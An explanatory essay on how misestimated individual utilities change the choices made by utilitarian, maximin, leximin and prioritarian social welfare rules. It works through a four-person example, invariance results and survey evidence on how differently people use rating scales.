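# How errors in estimated utilities affect utilitarian, maximin, leximin and prioritarian choices

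## What does it mean for a group's welfare to be misestimated?

Welfare economists and moral philosophers often rank options for a group in two steps. They assign a number to how well off each option would leave each person, then apply a rule that ranks the options using those numbers. *Introduction* (Adler and Norheim, 2022), the opening chapter of a volume on the ethics of public policy, represents each possible outcome as a list of wellbeing numbers, one per person, and calls the rule that ranks these lists a "social welfare function". The oldest such rule is the utilitarian one, which adds up the numbers and has shaped scholarship and government practice for centuries. Rules that favour people who are worse off are newer. John Rawls made one famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and another drew wide attention from philosophers only after a lecture Derek Parfit gave in 1991.

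Arguments about these rules usually take people's utilities as given, but a ministry, a hospital committee or a piece of software that has to act has only estimates. These will be too high for some people and too low for others. How much harm this does depends on how large the errors are, whose utilities they affect, which options they occur in, and which rule combines the estimates.

### People, options and estimates

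The utility $u_i(x)$ is a number for how well off person $i$ is under option $x$. The scale is meant to be comparable between people, so that a 5 stands for the same level of welfare whoever has it. Four people and three options are enough to show most of what can happen.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 23 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 23 |

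Option A is very good for three people and dreadful for Ana. B and C spread a smaller total more evenly.

The agent never sees this table. It has estimates,

$$\hat u_i(x) = u_i(x) + e_i(x),$$

where $e_i(x)$ is the error for that person under that option. Twelve utilities, so twelve errors. The simplest thing the agent can do is to treat the estimates as the truth and take the option that scores best on them, which is the plug-in choice. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner’s Problem*, studies a version of it from machine learning. A planner draws a finite sample from each of several groups, picks the model with the best welfare on the samples, and wants to know how far that model's true welfare falls short of the best available.

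### Four aggregates

An aggregate is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into a ranking of options for the group. The utilitarian rule, or sum, ranks options by

$$W_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x),$$

which gives the same order as the average when the group is fixed. A comes first, with 27 against 23 and 23. Ana's 1 counts like any other number in the total.

Maximin ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person, $\min_i u_i(x)$. A scores 1, while B and C tie at 5.

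Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on until the options differ. Sorted from lowest to highest, B's utilities are 5, 5, 6, 7 and C's are 5, 6, 6, 6. The lowest are equal and C's second-lowest is higher, so C is best, and Dev's extra point under B never enters the comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Rawls endorsed leximin, though he applied it to "primary goods" such as income and opportunities, not to welfare.

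A prioritarian rule adds up transformed utilities,

$$W_g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(u_i(x)),$$

with $g$ strictly increasing and strictly concave. Concave means that $g$ rises ever more slowly, so that a gain of a given size adds more the worse off its recipient is. With the natural logarithm as $g$, the totals are 6.98 for C, 6.96 for B and 6.47 for A. There are as many prioritarian rules as there are concave functions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) puts it, utilitarianism is a single ranking and prioritarianism a whole family of them. Adler and Norheim place that family between the sum, with no priority for the worse off, and leximin, with absolute priority.

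Two subfamilies do most of the work in practice. The first is the Atkinson family, after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

$$g(u) = \frac{u^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta} \ \text{ for } \eta \neq 1, \qquad g(u) = \ln u \ \text{ for } \eta = 1.$$

The second is the Kolm-Pollak family:

$$g(u) = -e^{-\alpha u}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The parameters $\eta$ and $\alpha$ measure aversion to inequality, and $\eta = 0$ gives the plain sum. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, state both formulas for incomes but note that the analysis holds for any cardinal index of advantage that is comparable between people. In the Atkinson family, the priority between two people depends on the ratio of their levels. At $\eta = 3$, a small gain for one person counts $2^3 = 8$ times as much as the same gain for someone twice as well off. In the Kolm-Pollak family, the priority depends on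 the difference between their levels. At $\alpha = 1$, each further unit of utility divides a person's weight by about 2.7.

People disagree about how large $\eta$ should be, and their answers depend on how a survey frames the question. Surveys usually use a "leaky bucket" question, which asks how much of a transfer from rich to poor may be lost before the transfer stops being worth making. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite two surveys with average coefficients of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. They propose instead to imagine two people with the same income, let one income rise without limit, and ask how far the other may fall if social welfare is to stay the same. At $\eta = 1$ or below, it may fall to zero, which they count against the values 0.5 and 1, both common in applied work. At $\eta = 2$, half of the initial income is protected, and at $\eta = 3$,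 about 70%. All these figures concern income, so they combine priority for the worse off with the smaller benefit that extra money brings to a rich person. They don't transfer directly to utilities, which already account for the second effect.

In the running example, option A still comes first at $\eta = 0.5$, but C comes first when $\eta$ is just under two thirds or higher.

A total of 6.98 logarithms is hard to set beside a total of 23 utilities. The equally distributed equivalent solves this. It is the utility which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution:

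$$E(x) = g^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(u_i(x))\right).$$

For the two families this works out as

$$E_\eta(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(x)^{1-\eta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\eta}}, \qquad E_\alpha(x) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\alpha u_i(x)}\right),$$

and $E_\eta$ becomes the geometric mean at $\eta = 1$. Computer scientists know $E_\eta$ as the power mean with exponent $p = 1-\eta$. *Optimal Voting* (2026) and *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) both use it because one parameter covers several well-established rules. At $p = 1$ it is the average, at $p = 0$ the geometric mean (also called Nash welfare), and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The sum and maximin therefore fit on the same scale as the prioritarian rules. Leximin does not, since no numerical score can represent its ranking, as Adler and Norheim note.

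| Aggregate | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (average) | 6.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | A |
| Maximin (minimum) | 1 | 5 | 5 | B and C |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 1$ | 5.05 | 5.69 | 5.73 | C |
| Kolm-Pollak, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.38 | 5.47 | 5.64 | C |
| Leximin (sorted) | 1, 8, 9, 9 | 5, 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 6, 6 | C |

For a desirable quantity, the prioritarian equivalent never exceeds the average. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024), which applies the Kolm-Pollak version to travel distances, treats the gap between the two as a penalty for inequality. Under the Atkinson rule in the table, the penalty is 1.70 for A and 0.02 for C.

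### Why utilities must be comparable

So far, we have assumed that Ana's and Ben's utilities are on the same scale. If we multiply Ana's three utilities by ten, she still ranks the options as before, and the ratios between her gains and losses stay the same. But the totals become 36 for A and 68 for B and C, so A drops from first to last. If nothing ties Ana's scale to other people's, the old and new tables hold the same information, and there is no fact about which option has the largest total.

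Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with more than two options, no rule can accept every possible set of individual rankings, always produce a complete and consistent order, respect unanimous preference, rank each pair of options only by what people think of that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the result, for welfare, to the lack of comparisons between people, and shows that even partial comparisons are enough to escape it. Maximin and leximin need comparable levels of welfare (is Ana worse off than Ben?), while the sum needs comparable gains and losses. The Atkinson rules also need a scale with a meaningful zero, and *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) lists specifying such a scale among the choices a prioritarian has to make. The Kolm-Pollak rules don't need a zero, because adding a constant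 to everyone's utility adds the same constant to the equivalent. But they do need a fixed unit, because the meaning of $\alpha$ depends on how large one unit of utility is.

Whether one person's welfare can be meaningfully compared with another's depends on what welfare is. Such comparisons are harder to defend for felt pleasure, which each person knows only through their own experience, than for resources or opportunities. If there were no fact about whether a score of 5 means the same level of welfare for Ana as for Ben, no estimate of it could be wrong, so describing welfare as misestimated assumes that some such fact exists.

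### Kinds of error

Noise is random error that averages to zero over repeated estimates, so an agent can reduce it by asking again or sampling more people. Bias does not average to zero, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. Noise can also be greater for some groups than for others. Cousins observes that researchers often study marginalised groups less, so a planner has less data about them and is more likely to overfit. A model that looks fair on the sample can then be systematically worse for those groups.

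Random error in estimated utilities can also bias the estimate of welfare. A sample average is an unbiased estimate of one group's expected utility, but Cousins points out that in general no unbiased estimator of welfare exists, because most aggregates are not linear in the utilities. In many cases the bias shrinks as samples grow. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that biased estimates can still converge to the true welfare, at a speed that depends heavily on the aggregate.

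Errors also have shapes. An agent may place all of one person's utilities too high or too low by the same amount, which is an offset. Or it may exaggerate or compress one person's differences, which is a stretch. Together,

$$\hat u_i(x) = a_i\,u_i(x) + b_i,$$

with $b_i$ the offset and $a_i$ the stretch. Ana's true utilities under A, B and C are 1, 5 and 5. An offset of 2 turns them into 3, 7 and 7, and a stretch of 1.5 into 1.5, 7.5 and 7.5. Whether such a bias cancels out of the group's ranking depends on the aggregate.

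There is direct evidence that people's own reports differ in both ways. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues put calibration questions to about 3,350 workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk. The questions were designed to have the same objective answer for everybody, so that differences in the answers would reveal differences in how people use the scale. They found substantial differences, so one person's 7 out of 10 may mean the same as another's 5. Their framework describes these differences with a "shifter" parameter, which captures where a respondent centres the scale, and a "stretcher", which captures how widely the respondent spreads answers over it. Because the differences were associated with demographic traits, an agent that takes reports at face value may misjudge whole groups in the same direction.

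Some distortions affect everyone in the same way, so that $\hat u_i(x) = \varphi(u_i(x))$ for a single increasing function $\varphi$. Researchers who use wellbeing surveys almost always assume that $\varphi$ is linear, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) tests how results change as it becomes more curved. A curved $\varphi$ can make a utilitarian choose as a prioritarian would. For example, a utilitarian agent whose estimates are the logarithms of true utilities will choose C, as would a prioritarian with perfect information and a logarithmic $g$, so an observer could not tell the two apart from that choice alone.

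Finally, errors can be independent between people or shared. If an interviewer mishears Ben, the error is independent, whereas a false belief about what option B involves shifts everybody's estimate for B. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) treats a related problem, in which several agents score the same candidates, each with some error. When the errors are Gaussian, independent and have equal variance, the sum of the scores is the best guide. With 20 agents whose errors are correlated and 4 independent ones, the sum mostly reflects the 20. Multiplying the scores does worse, because if one independent agent mistakenly doubles a candidate's score, the product doubles, but if $k$ correlated agents do so, it grows by a factor of $2^k$.

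Those scores are opinions about one thing and the utilities in the table belong to four different people, but the same arithmetic applies. A false belief that doubles all four estimates for B multiplies their product by 16. Part of that increase is an effect of the units, since the geometric mean only doubles, but doubling is still enough to put B first.

### A wrong value, a wrong ranking, a worse choice

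The mildest kind of damage is a wrong value, meaning that the group's estimated welfare under an option differs from its true welfare. Suppose the agent uses the sum and overestimates everyone by 2 under every option. Each average is too high by 2, but the order of the options stays the same, so the agent still chooses A. The mistake matters only if somebody compares the estimate with something outside the table. For example, C would pass a fixed standard of 7 with its estimated average of 7.75, though its true average is 5.75.

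A ranking error puts options in the wrong order, but it may not make the choice worse. Suppose the agent estimates Ana's utility under C as 4.9 instead of 5. Under maximin, the agent then ranks B above C, although the two are equally good, and chooses B. The worst-off person still gets 5, the same as under C.

What the group actually loses by the choice is regret: the true welfare of the best option minus the true welfare of the chosen one, both under the same aggregate. In equally distributed equivalents,

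$$R = E(x^*) - E(\hat x),$$

where $x^*$ is the best option on the true utilities and $\hat x$ is the plug-in choice. The table of equivalents gives the possible values. An agent that means to follow the Atkinson rule with $\eta = 1$ loses 0.04 by taking B and 0.69 by taking A. Under maximin, taking A costs 4. For leximin there is no score to subtract, so one has to say at which rank the loss falls: taking B in place of C costs one unit at the second-lowest place.

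Computer scientists also use "regret" in another sense. In Cousins's 2022 paper, a single group's regret is what it loses compared with the option it would have picked for itself. By that measure, Ana's regret under option A is 4, even when the agent maximizes total utility and A is the right choice, with no regret for the group as a whole.

The size of an error is a poor guide to the regret it causes. If the agent estimates Dev's utility in option A at 6 instead of 9, A's total drops to 24, which still beats 23, and A had already lost under every other rule in the table. This error of 3 therefore changes no choice. If the agent instead gets Dev's utility right but estimates Ana's at 1.7 instead of 1, A's sum of logarithms rises from 6.47 to 7.00, just above C's 6.98, and an agent following that rule picks A. This error is less than a quarter the size of the first, but it causes a regret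 of 0.69 because it concerns the person with the most weight, in an option that was already close to first place. The same error would not change the choice under the sum of utilities or maximin.

### Maximin over people and maximin over states

An agent that distrusts its estimates may want to prepare for the worst by comparing options according to the worst way the facts could turn out, whatever aggregate it uses to combine people's welfare. This rule is maximin over states of the world. It differs from maximin over people, which compares options by the welfare of whoever is worst off.

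Both rules can lead to the same choice for unrelated reasons. Suppose the agent follows the sum and is unsure whether A gives Chloe and Dev 9 each or only 6 each. The total for A is then 27 or 21. If the agent judges each option by its worst case, it prefers B or C, whose total is 23 for certain. This gives no priority to Ana, whose welfare under A is 1 in both states. An agent that applies maximin over people to the true table also avoids A, but only because of Ana's low welfare.

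The two have been confused before, in the debate over Rawls's theory of justice. In that theory, people choose principles of justice in an "original position", without knowing what place in society they will occupy. Rawls used maximin over states to argue that they would reject utilitarianism. John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that this rule has absurd results for ordinary decisions. In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and a far better one that requires a flight. Because the plane could crash, somebody who looks only at the worst case must take the dull job, however small the risk. This counts against maximin over states but leaves open whether a group should put its worst-off member first when nobody is uncertain. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls had already called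 the criterion of fairness and the rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and offered reasons for the first that do not rest on the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he later accepted that the rule for uncertainty cannot by itself justify his principle of favouring the worst off.

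## Which systematic errors cancel out under which aggregate?

A bias in the estimates does not affect the choice if it leaves the options in their true order. Social choice theorists worked out when this happens while studying how much a planner must know about people's utilities to apply a given rule. Amartya Sen set up the framework in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), and d'Aspremont and Gevers used it in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977) to describe a planner's knowledge by an invariance axiom. Such an axiom requires the ranking of options to stay the same under a specified class of changes to the utility numbers, namely those that carry no information for the planner. For instance, if a planner can compare Ana's gains with Ben's but not their utility levels, then adding 6 to Ana's utility under every option changes nothing the planner knows,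 so it must not change the ranking.

Each of these axioms also implies that certain errors don't affect the ranking. For example, if adding 6 to all of Ana's utilities never changes the ranking, an agent that adds 6 by mistake still ranks the options correctly.

| Aggregate | One person's offset | One person's stretch | Same offset for all | Same stretch for all | Same increasing distortion for all |
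|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | cancels | no | cancels | cancels | no |
| Maximin, leximin | no | no | cancels | cancels | cancels |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 1$ (sum of logarithms) | no | cancels | no | cancels | no |
| Atkinson, other $\eta > 0$ | no | no | no | cancels | no |
| Kolm-Pollak | no | no | cancels | no | no |

"Cancels" means the error never changes the ranking, whatever the true utilities are. "No" means it can change the ranking, though it often won't. All stretches are positive, and the Atkinson rows assume positive utilities.

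### Why the errors cancel

Start with the sum. Suppose the agent applies one stretch $a > 0$ to everybody and a separate offset $b_i$ to each person. Then

$$\sum_i \hat u_i(x) = a\sum_i u_i(x) + \sum_i b_i .$$

The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels in every comparison, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the ranking.

This works because $b_i$ does not depend on $x$. An agent that overstates Ana by 6 under option B alone puts B's total at 29 and picks B over A, which leaves the group 4 units of utility worse off. The sum still ranks the options correctly when offsets are not constant, as long as the errors, added up over people, come to the same total for each option. For example, overstating Ana by 3 and understating Ben by 3 under B does not change the ranking. An offset is most likely to be constant when it comes from something about the person, such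 as a habit of cheerful answers, whereas a false belief about what B involves produces errors under B only.

Under maximin, let $\varphi$ be any strictly increasing function that the agent wrongly applies to everybody. Whoever has the lowest true utility also has the lowest distorted one, so

$$\min_i \varphi(u_i(x)) = \varphi\!\left(\min_i u_i(x)\right),$$

and $\varphi$ keeps the minima of the different options in order. The same reasoning works at every rank, which covers leximin: ties remain ties, and the first rank at which two options differ stays the first. The function must be *strictly* increasing, though. If everybody's reports stop at 5 because the scale has no higher number, B and C both look like 5, 5, 5, 5 and leximin can no longer separate them.

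When personal errors do not cancel, they often act as weights that nobody intended. Under the sum, a stretch $a_i$ multiplies person $i$'s gains and losses by $a_i$. Under an Atkinson rule with $\eta \neq 1$, the weight is $a_i^{1-\eta}$. At $\eta = 2$, doubling Ana's scale therefore halves her weight, because she now looks better off and so has less priority. At $\eta = 1$ the two effects balance exactly:

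$$\sum_i \ln(a_i u_i(x)) = \sum_i \ln a_i + \sum_i \ln u_i(x).$$

Under a Kolm-Pollak rule, a personal offset has a similar effect, with weight $e^{-\alpha b_i}$.

An error that is the same for everybody can still change the ranking under both prioritarian families. A shared stretch doesn't change the Atkinson ranking, because it multiplies every option's equivalent by the same factor, but a shared offset can. If the agent overstates all four people's utilities by 2 under every option, the sum of logarithms puts A first, because $3 \times 10 \times 11 \times 11 = 3630$ exceeds C's $7 \times 8 \times 8 \times 8 = 3584$. The offset makes Ana's 1 look much less extreme relative to the others' 8 and 9. Under Kolm-Pollak, a shared offset leaves the ranking unchanged, but a shared stretch by $c$ has the same effect on it as replacing $\alpha$ with $c\alpha$. An agent that means to use $\alpha =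 1$ but records a 0-to-10 scale as 0 to 1 has an effective $\alpha$ of 0.1, and it also picks A.

### Three distortions of the same table

The table below shows how three errors affect the sum and maximin. The numbers are the estimated scores for A, B and C, in that order.

| Error | Sum | Choice | Maximin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27, 23, 23 | A | 1, 5, 5 | B or C |
| Ana overstated by 6 | 33, 29, 29 | A | 7, 5, 6 | A |
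| Ana's scale tripled | 29, 33, 33 | B or C | 3, 5, 6 | C |
| Logarithm of every utility | 6.47, 6.96, 6.98 | C | 0, 1.61, 1.61 | B or C |

Overstating Ana by 6 turns her utilities in A, B and C into 7, 11 and 11. Every total rises by 6, so the sum still favours A. A maximin agent now believes that nobody is below 7 in A, while Ben is at 5 in B and three people are at 6 in C. It therefore picks A, and the worst-off person ends up with 1 instead of 5.

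Tripling Ana's scale does the opposite. Her loss from A now looks like 12 units instead of 4, which outweighs the 8 units that the others gain, so the sum rejects A. Maximin still rejects A, but it would choose A if the agent multiplied Ana's utilities by 7, because her 1 would look like a 7. Any factor above 2 is enough to change the sum's choice.

When the estimates are logarithms of the true utilities, maximin still chooses the same option, but the option with the largest sum becomes C. If every estimate is instead the exponential of the true utility, a prioritarian who adds up the logarithms of the estimates gets the sum of the true utilities, and so makes the same choice as a utilitarian who knows the true utilities.

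A personal offset can change the choice more easily under another rule than under maximin. In this example, maximin favours A only if the agent overstates Ana's utility by more than 5. Under the sum of logarithms, any overstatement above 1 is enough, since A and C tie at an offset of exactly 1, where $2 \times 648 = 6 \times 216 = 1296$.

### No aggregate covers everything

Personal offsets and common distortions both cancel only under a dictatorship. If two kinds of error each leave the ranking unchanged, making one after the other also leaves it unchanged. Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 10. Adding 100 to Ben's, 200 to Chloe's and 300 to Dev's separates the four people's ranges, so a single increasing function can distort each range differently. Subtracting the same offsets afterwards leaves each person's utilities with their own increasing distortion, and the ranking still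 cannot have changed. It can therefore depend only on how each person orders the options, and Arrow's theorem then leaves only a dictatorship.

The theorems of d'Aspremont and Gevers cover rules that treat people anonymously, prefer an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and rank two options using only people's utilities in those two. Among these rules, the sum is the only one under which errors always cancel when they add a separate constant to each person's utilities and multiply everyone's by the same positive factor. Leximin is the only one under which errors always cancel when they apply the same increasing distortion to everyone's utilities. This second result also requires that people whose own utility is the same in every option have no influence on the ranking, and it excludes leximin's mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best off. Plain maximin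 is not among these rules because it can ignore a gain to someone who isn't the worst off, even when nobody loses.

They also prove that a shared zero doesn't help if each person has their own unit and nobody knows where the zero lies. Suppose the agent doubles Ana's utilities, adds 1 to everyone's, and then halves Ana's. Ana ends up 0.5 higher and everybody else 1 higher. So if rescaling one person's utilities and adding the same offset to everyone's both cancel, offsets that differ between people must cancel too, and Arrow's result applies again. The sum of logarithms avoids Arrow's result only because a common offset does not cancel under it.

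Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use theorems of this kind to justify limiting an automated policymaker to the power means, which excludes the Kolm-Pollak rules. In their model, people report utilities within fixed bounds, and they rightly warn that bounds do not make the reports comparable. If each of our four people gave 0 to their worst option and 10 to their best, A, B and C would each get a 0 from somebody. All three options would then tie under both maximin and the product of utilities.

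### Rawls's informational argument

Rawls thought it an advantage of maximin that it requires little information. In *A Theory of Justice* he argues that, once we have identified the worst-off group, we need only ordinal judgments of whether its members are better off under one arrangement or another. We don't need to know by how much, or how far behind the others they are. A utilitarian, by contrast, has to compare the sizes of everyone's gains and losses.

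The offset of 6 preserves Ana's own order of the options, since 7 is still below 11. An agent that already knows Ana is the worst-off person and looks only at her therefore correctly prefers B and C to A, and it would do so under any increasing distortion of her scale. But if the agent uses the same estimates to find out who is worst off, it sees Ana at 11 under B and C, so it compares Ben's 5 and 6 with Ana's inflated 7 under A and wrongly prefers A. Rawls is therefore right about everything that follows the identification of the worst-off person, but the identification itself requires comparing levels between people, and a personal offset distorts those comparisons.

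Rawls has a partial answer, because his principle concerns social groups and their primary goods. An official can look up incomes, and a cheerful temperament does not change them. But somebody still has to combine income, opportunities and the other primary goods into one index. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects that this replaces the problem of comparing utilities with one just as hard, because it is unclear why the same index should apply to two people with very different aims in life.

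d'Aspremont and Gevers doubted the informational advantage for another reason. They thought that leximin's saving was "illusory" once we allow comparisons between people at all, since the natural assumption is then that both levels and gains are comparable. As a point about the cost of collecting information, that seems fair. It carries less weight for an agent whose information is wrong. If everyone's scale is curved in the same way, the agent may believe that it can compare gains and be mistaken, and then the sum can go wrong where leximin does not.

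### Comparisons known only within bounds

An agent may know that its comparisons between people are roughly right. Sen's example is the burning of Rome. We hardly need an exact rate of exchange between Nero's pleasure and each Roman's suffering to say that total welfare fell. Sen proposed specifying a range of admissible stretches for each person and ranking one option above another only if its total is larger for every combination of stretches in those ranges. He called this partial comparability.

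Applied to the example, this says exactly how much error the choice of A can bear. Moving from C to A costs Ana 4 and gives Ben, Chloe and Dev 2, 3 and 3. Suppose that each person's stretch lies somewhere between $1/k$ and $k$. The combination least favourable to A gives Ana $k$ and the other three $1/k$, so A is certain to have the larger total if

$$\frac{8}{k} - 4k > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k < \sqrt{2}.$$

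A beats C as long as no two people's units differ by a factor of 2 or more, and A beats B under the same condition. B and C have equal true totals and differ by one unit moved between Ben and Dev, so any doubt about the units leaves them unranked. As the admissible ranges widen, fewer pairs can be ranked, until an option ranks above another only when it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. No pair in our table meets that condition.

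*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) generalized this idea. Pivato starts from an incomplete list of judgments of the form "this change benefits her more than that change benefits him", and considers all the utility functions that fit the list. One change for the group ranks above another if it produces the larger total gain under all of these functions. Under certain conditions, this is the smallest ranking that satisfies basic requirements of consistency, anonymity and respect for unanimous gains. Any other ranking that meets those requirements must include all of its comparisons, so somebody who rejects utilitarianism but accepts the requirements has to accept those comparisons too.

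Pivato's 2009 paper treats levels of welfare in a similar way. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, few people would hesitate to say that Zara is better off. If their circumstances are much the same, it may be impossible to say who is better off. Pivato argues that such crude comparisons already settle many public questions, such as whether to move wealth from the extremely rich to the destitute. Bounds on personal offsets can settle a choice under maximin, just as bounds on stretches can under the sum. In the example, C beats A under maximin as long as every person's offset is smaller than 2.5 in either direction.

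A gap in such a ranking may mean that we don't know who is better off, or that there is no fact about who is. The method and its main drawback are the same either way. It gives no guidance about an unranked pair, and one far-fetched combination of stretches can leave a pair unranked even when nearly all the others rank it the same way.

### How differently people use scales

How wide would realistic bounds be? For self-reports, the calibration questions of Benjamin and colleagues give an idea.

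Nine of the 18 questions are visual and ask respondents to rate how dark a circle is, how curvy a line is, or how large a region is on a map of an invented continent. The other nine each describe a situation, such as the respondent having trouble remembering things, and ask for a rating of that part of life. Respondents answer every question on a slider from 0 to 100. Of the 5,970 people who completed the survey, 3,358 passed the quality checks.

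Any two respondents' answers were related roughly linearly, so an offset and a stretch describe most of the difference between them. The offsets had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The stretches averaged 1 by construction, and 95% of them lay between 0.4 and 1.6. In a sum of raw reports, someone at the top of that range therefore has four times the weight of someone at the bottom, well beyond the factor of 2 at which A's lead in the example stops being certain.

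For large groups, the sum is safer than this suggests. If $\Delta_i$ is person $i$'s true gain from one option over another, then the average estimated gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i \Delta_i = \bar a\,\bar\Delta + \operatorname{Cov}(a,\Delta).$$

Some errors stretch a person's utility scale, so that their gains and losses both look larger than they are. These errors average out in a utilitarian sum unless the people whose scales are stretched tend to be the winners or tend to be the losers. They don't average out under maximin, because it judges each option only by the utility of its worst-off person.

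A personal stretch cancels under the prioritarian sum of logarithms, as the table says, but only if it is a stretch from zero, and real respondents don't seem to stretch their answers that way. In the data, the stretch pivots around a rating of about 60, so somebody who uses little of the scale reports misery as something close to the middle. If the example's utilities are tenths of the 0-to-100 scale, and Ana's stretch is 0.4 while the others answer like the average respondent, her 1 under A becomes a 4 and her 5 under B and C becomes 5.6. Maximin still rejects A, but A now has the highest sum of logarithms. This happens whenever Ana's stretch is below about 0.86, as it is for about a third of respondents in the fitted distribution.

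Even under the sum, how fully offsets cancel depends on when the agent asks about each option. Benjamin and colleagues asked 2,472 of the respondents the same questions again, typically seven weeks later. About 55% of the variance in offsets was persistent, compared with 89% for stretches. If Ana rates option A in March and option B in May, part of her offset will have changed in between and will not cancel.

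Adjusting for a person's demographic group would not help much, because all the measured traits together explained only 7% of the variance in offsets and 14% of the variance in stretches. Unemployed respondents did have stretches about 0.13 larger than comparable people in full-time work.

This description does not cover rounding or a curve that everybody shares. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some respondents round their answers to a few focal values, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does. If everyone used only 0, 5 and 10, leximin could no longer distinguish B from C. If only some people round, the distortion also differs between people. Calibration questions cannot detect a shared curve, because it creates no differences between respondents. Such a curve does not affect leximin, but it can change which option has the largest total. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*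 reports that, across more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers, mild curvature seldom changed whether something appeared to raise or lower wellbeing but made the relative sizes of effects unreliable. A utilitarian needs those relative sizes to weigh Ana's loss against three other people's gains. In the example, the curve would have to be fairly strong to change the utilitarian choice, since A still has the largest total if every estimate is the square root of the true utility.

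The calibration study's sample does not represent the population, and a habit that shows up in judging grey circles may not carry over fully to judging one's life. Shared habits accounted for roughly three fifths of the differences in scale use across topics. In one encouraging check, respondents rated their height on the 0-to-100 scale and also gave it in feet and inches. Correcting for scale use raised the standardized slope between the two from 0.49 to 0.85. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) reports two very favourable reviews of an interim version of the paper.

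The correction works best for quantities such as a group's average wellbeing, which is what a utilitarian needs. Maximin, leximin and prioritarian rules depend on each person's level, and Benjamin and colleagues advise against using the correction for individuals. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical standard error of one person's estimated offset was 4.1 points, nearly half the spread of the estimates, and dividing by a badly estimated stretch can produce absurd values. An agent that corrected every person's answers would remove some of the bias but add random error.

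## What does random noise do to a sum and to a minimum?

In the example with four people, random noise misleads an agent that maximizes the sum more often than one that follows maximin. This may be surprising, because errors can offset each other in a sum. An error that is the same under every option can drop out of the comparison between them, but random errors differ from option to option, so they can cancel only between people. If the agent overrates Ana a little and underrates Ben by about as much, the total is nearly right. A minimum is one person's estimate, so nothing offsets its error.

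Suppose that each estimate has an error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, independent of all the other errors. Where a calculation needs a specific distribution, we assume the errors are normal. The examples use $s = 2$, which is large but plausible on a 0-to-10 scale. About a third of the estimates then miss by more than 2 points.

### What happens to the error as the group grows

The variances of independent errors add up, so the total of $n$ estimates has an error with variance $ns^2$. Dividing by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$:

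$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\right) = \frac{ns^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The standard deviation is therefore $s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 2$ it is 1 for four people and 0.06 for a thousand.

The error in the minimum depends on how far the other people's utilities are above the lowest. Under option A, Ana has a utility of 1 and the next-lowest person has 8. The lowest estimate is almost always Ana's, so the error in the minimum is just the error in her estimate, with standard deviation $s$.

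Under option B, Ana and Ben both have 5, and the estimated minimum is whichever of their estimates happens to be lower (or Chloe's or Dev's, if one of those is lower still). This makes it too low on average. For two people, the lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

$$\min(\hat u_1, \hat u_2) = \frac{\hat u_1 + \hat u_2}{2} - \frac{|\hat u_1 - \hat u_2|}{2}.$$

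If both people have the same true utility, the first term equals that utility on average, and the second term can only lower the estimate. With normal noise, the average distance between the two estimates is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the estimated minimum is too low by $s/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about $0.56s$.

The bias never goes the other way. The lowest estimate cannot be higher than the estimate for the person who is truly worst off, and that estimate is right on average. How far down the bias goes depends on how many people are near the bottom. It is largest when everybody has the same true utility:

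| People, all with equal true utility | Standard deviation of the average | Bias of the minimum | Standard deviation of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.71s$ | $-0.56s$ | $0.83s$ |
| 4 | $0.50s$ | $-1.03s$ | $0.70s$ |
| 10 | $0.32s$ | $-1.54s$ | $0.59s$ |
| 100 | $0.10s$ | $-2.51s$ | $0.43s$ |
| 1,000 | $0.03s$ | $-3.24s$ | $0.35s$ |

As the group grows, the estimated minimum becomes slightly more stable, but around a value that is further and further from the truth.

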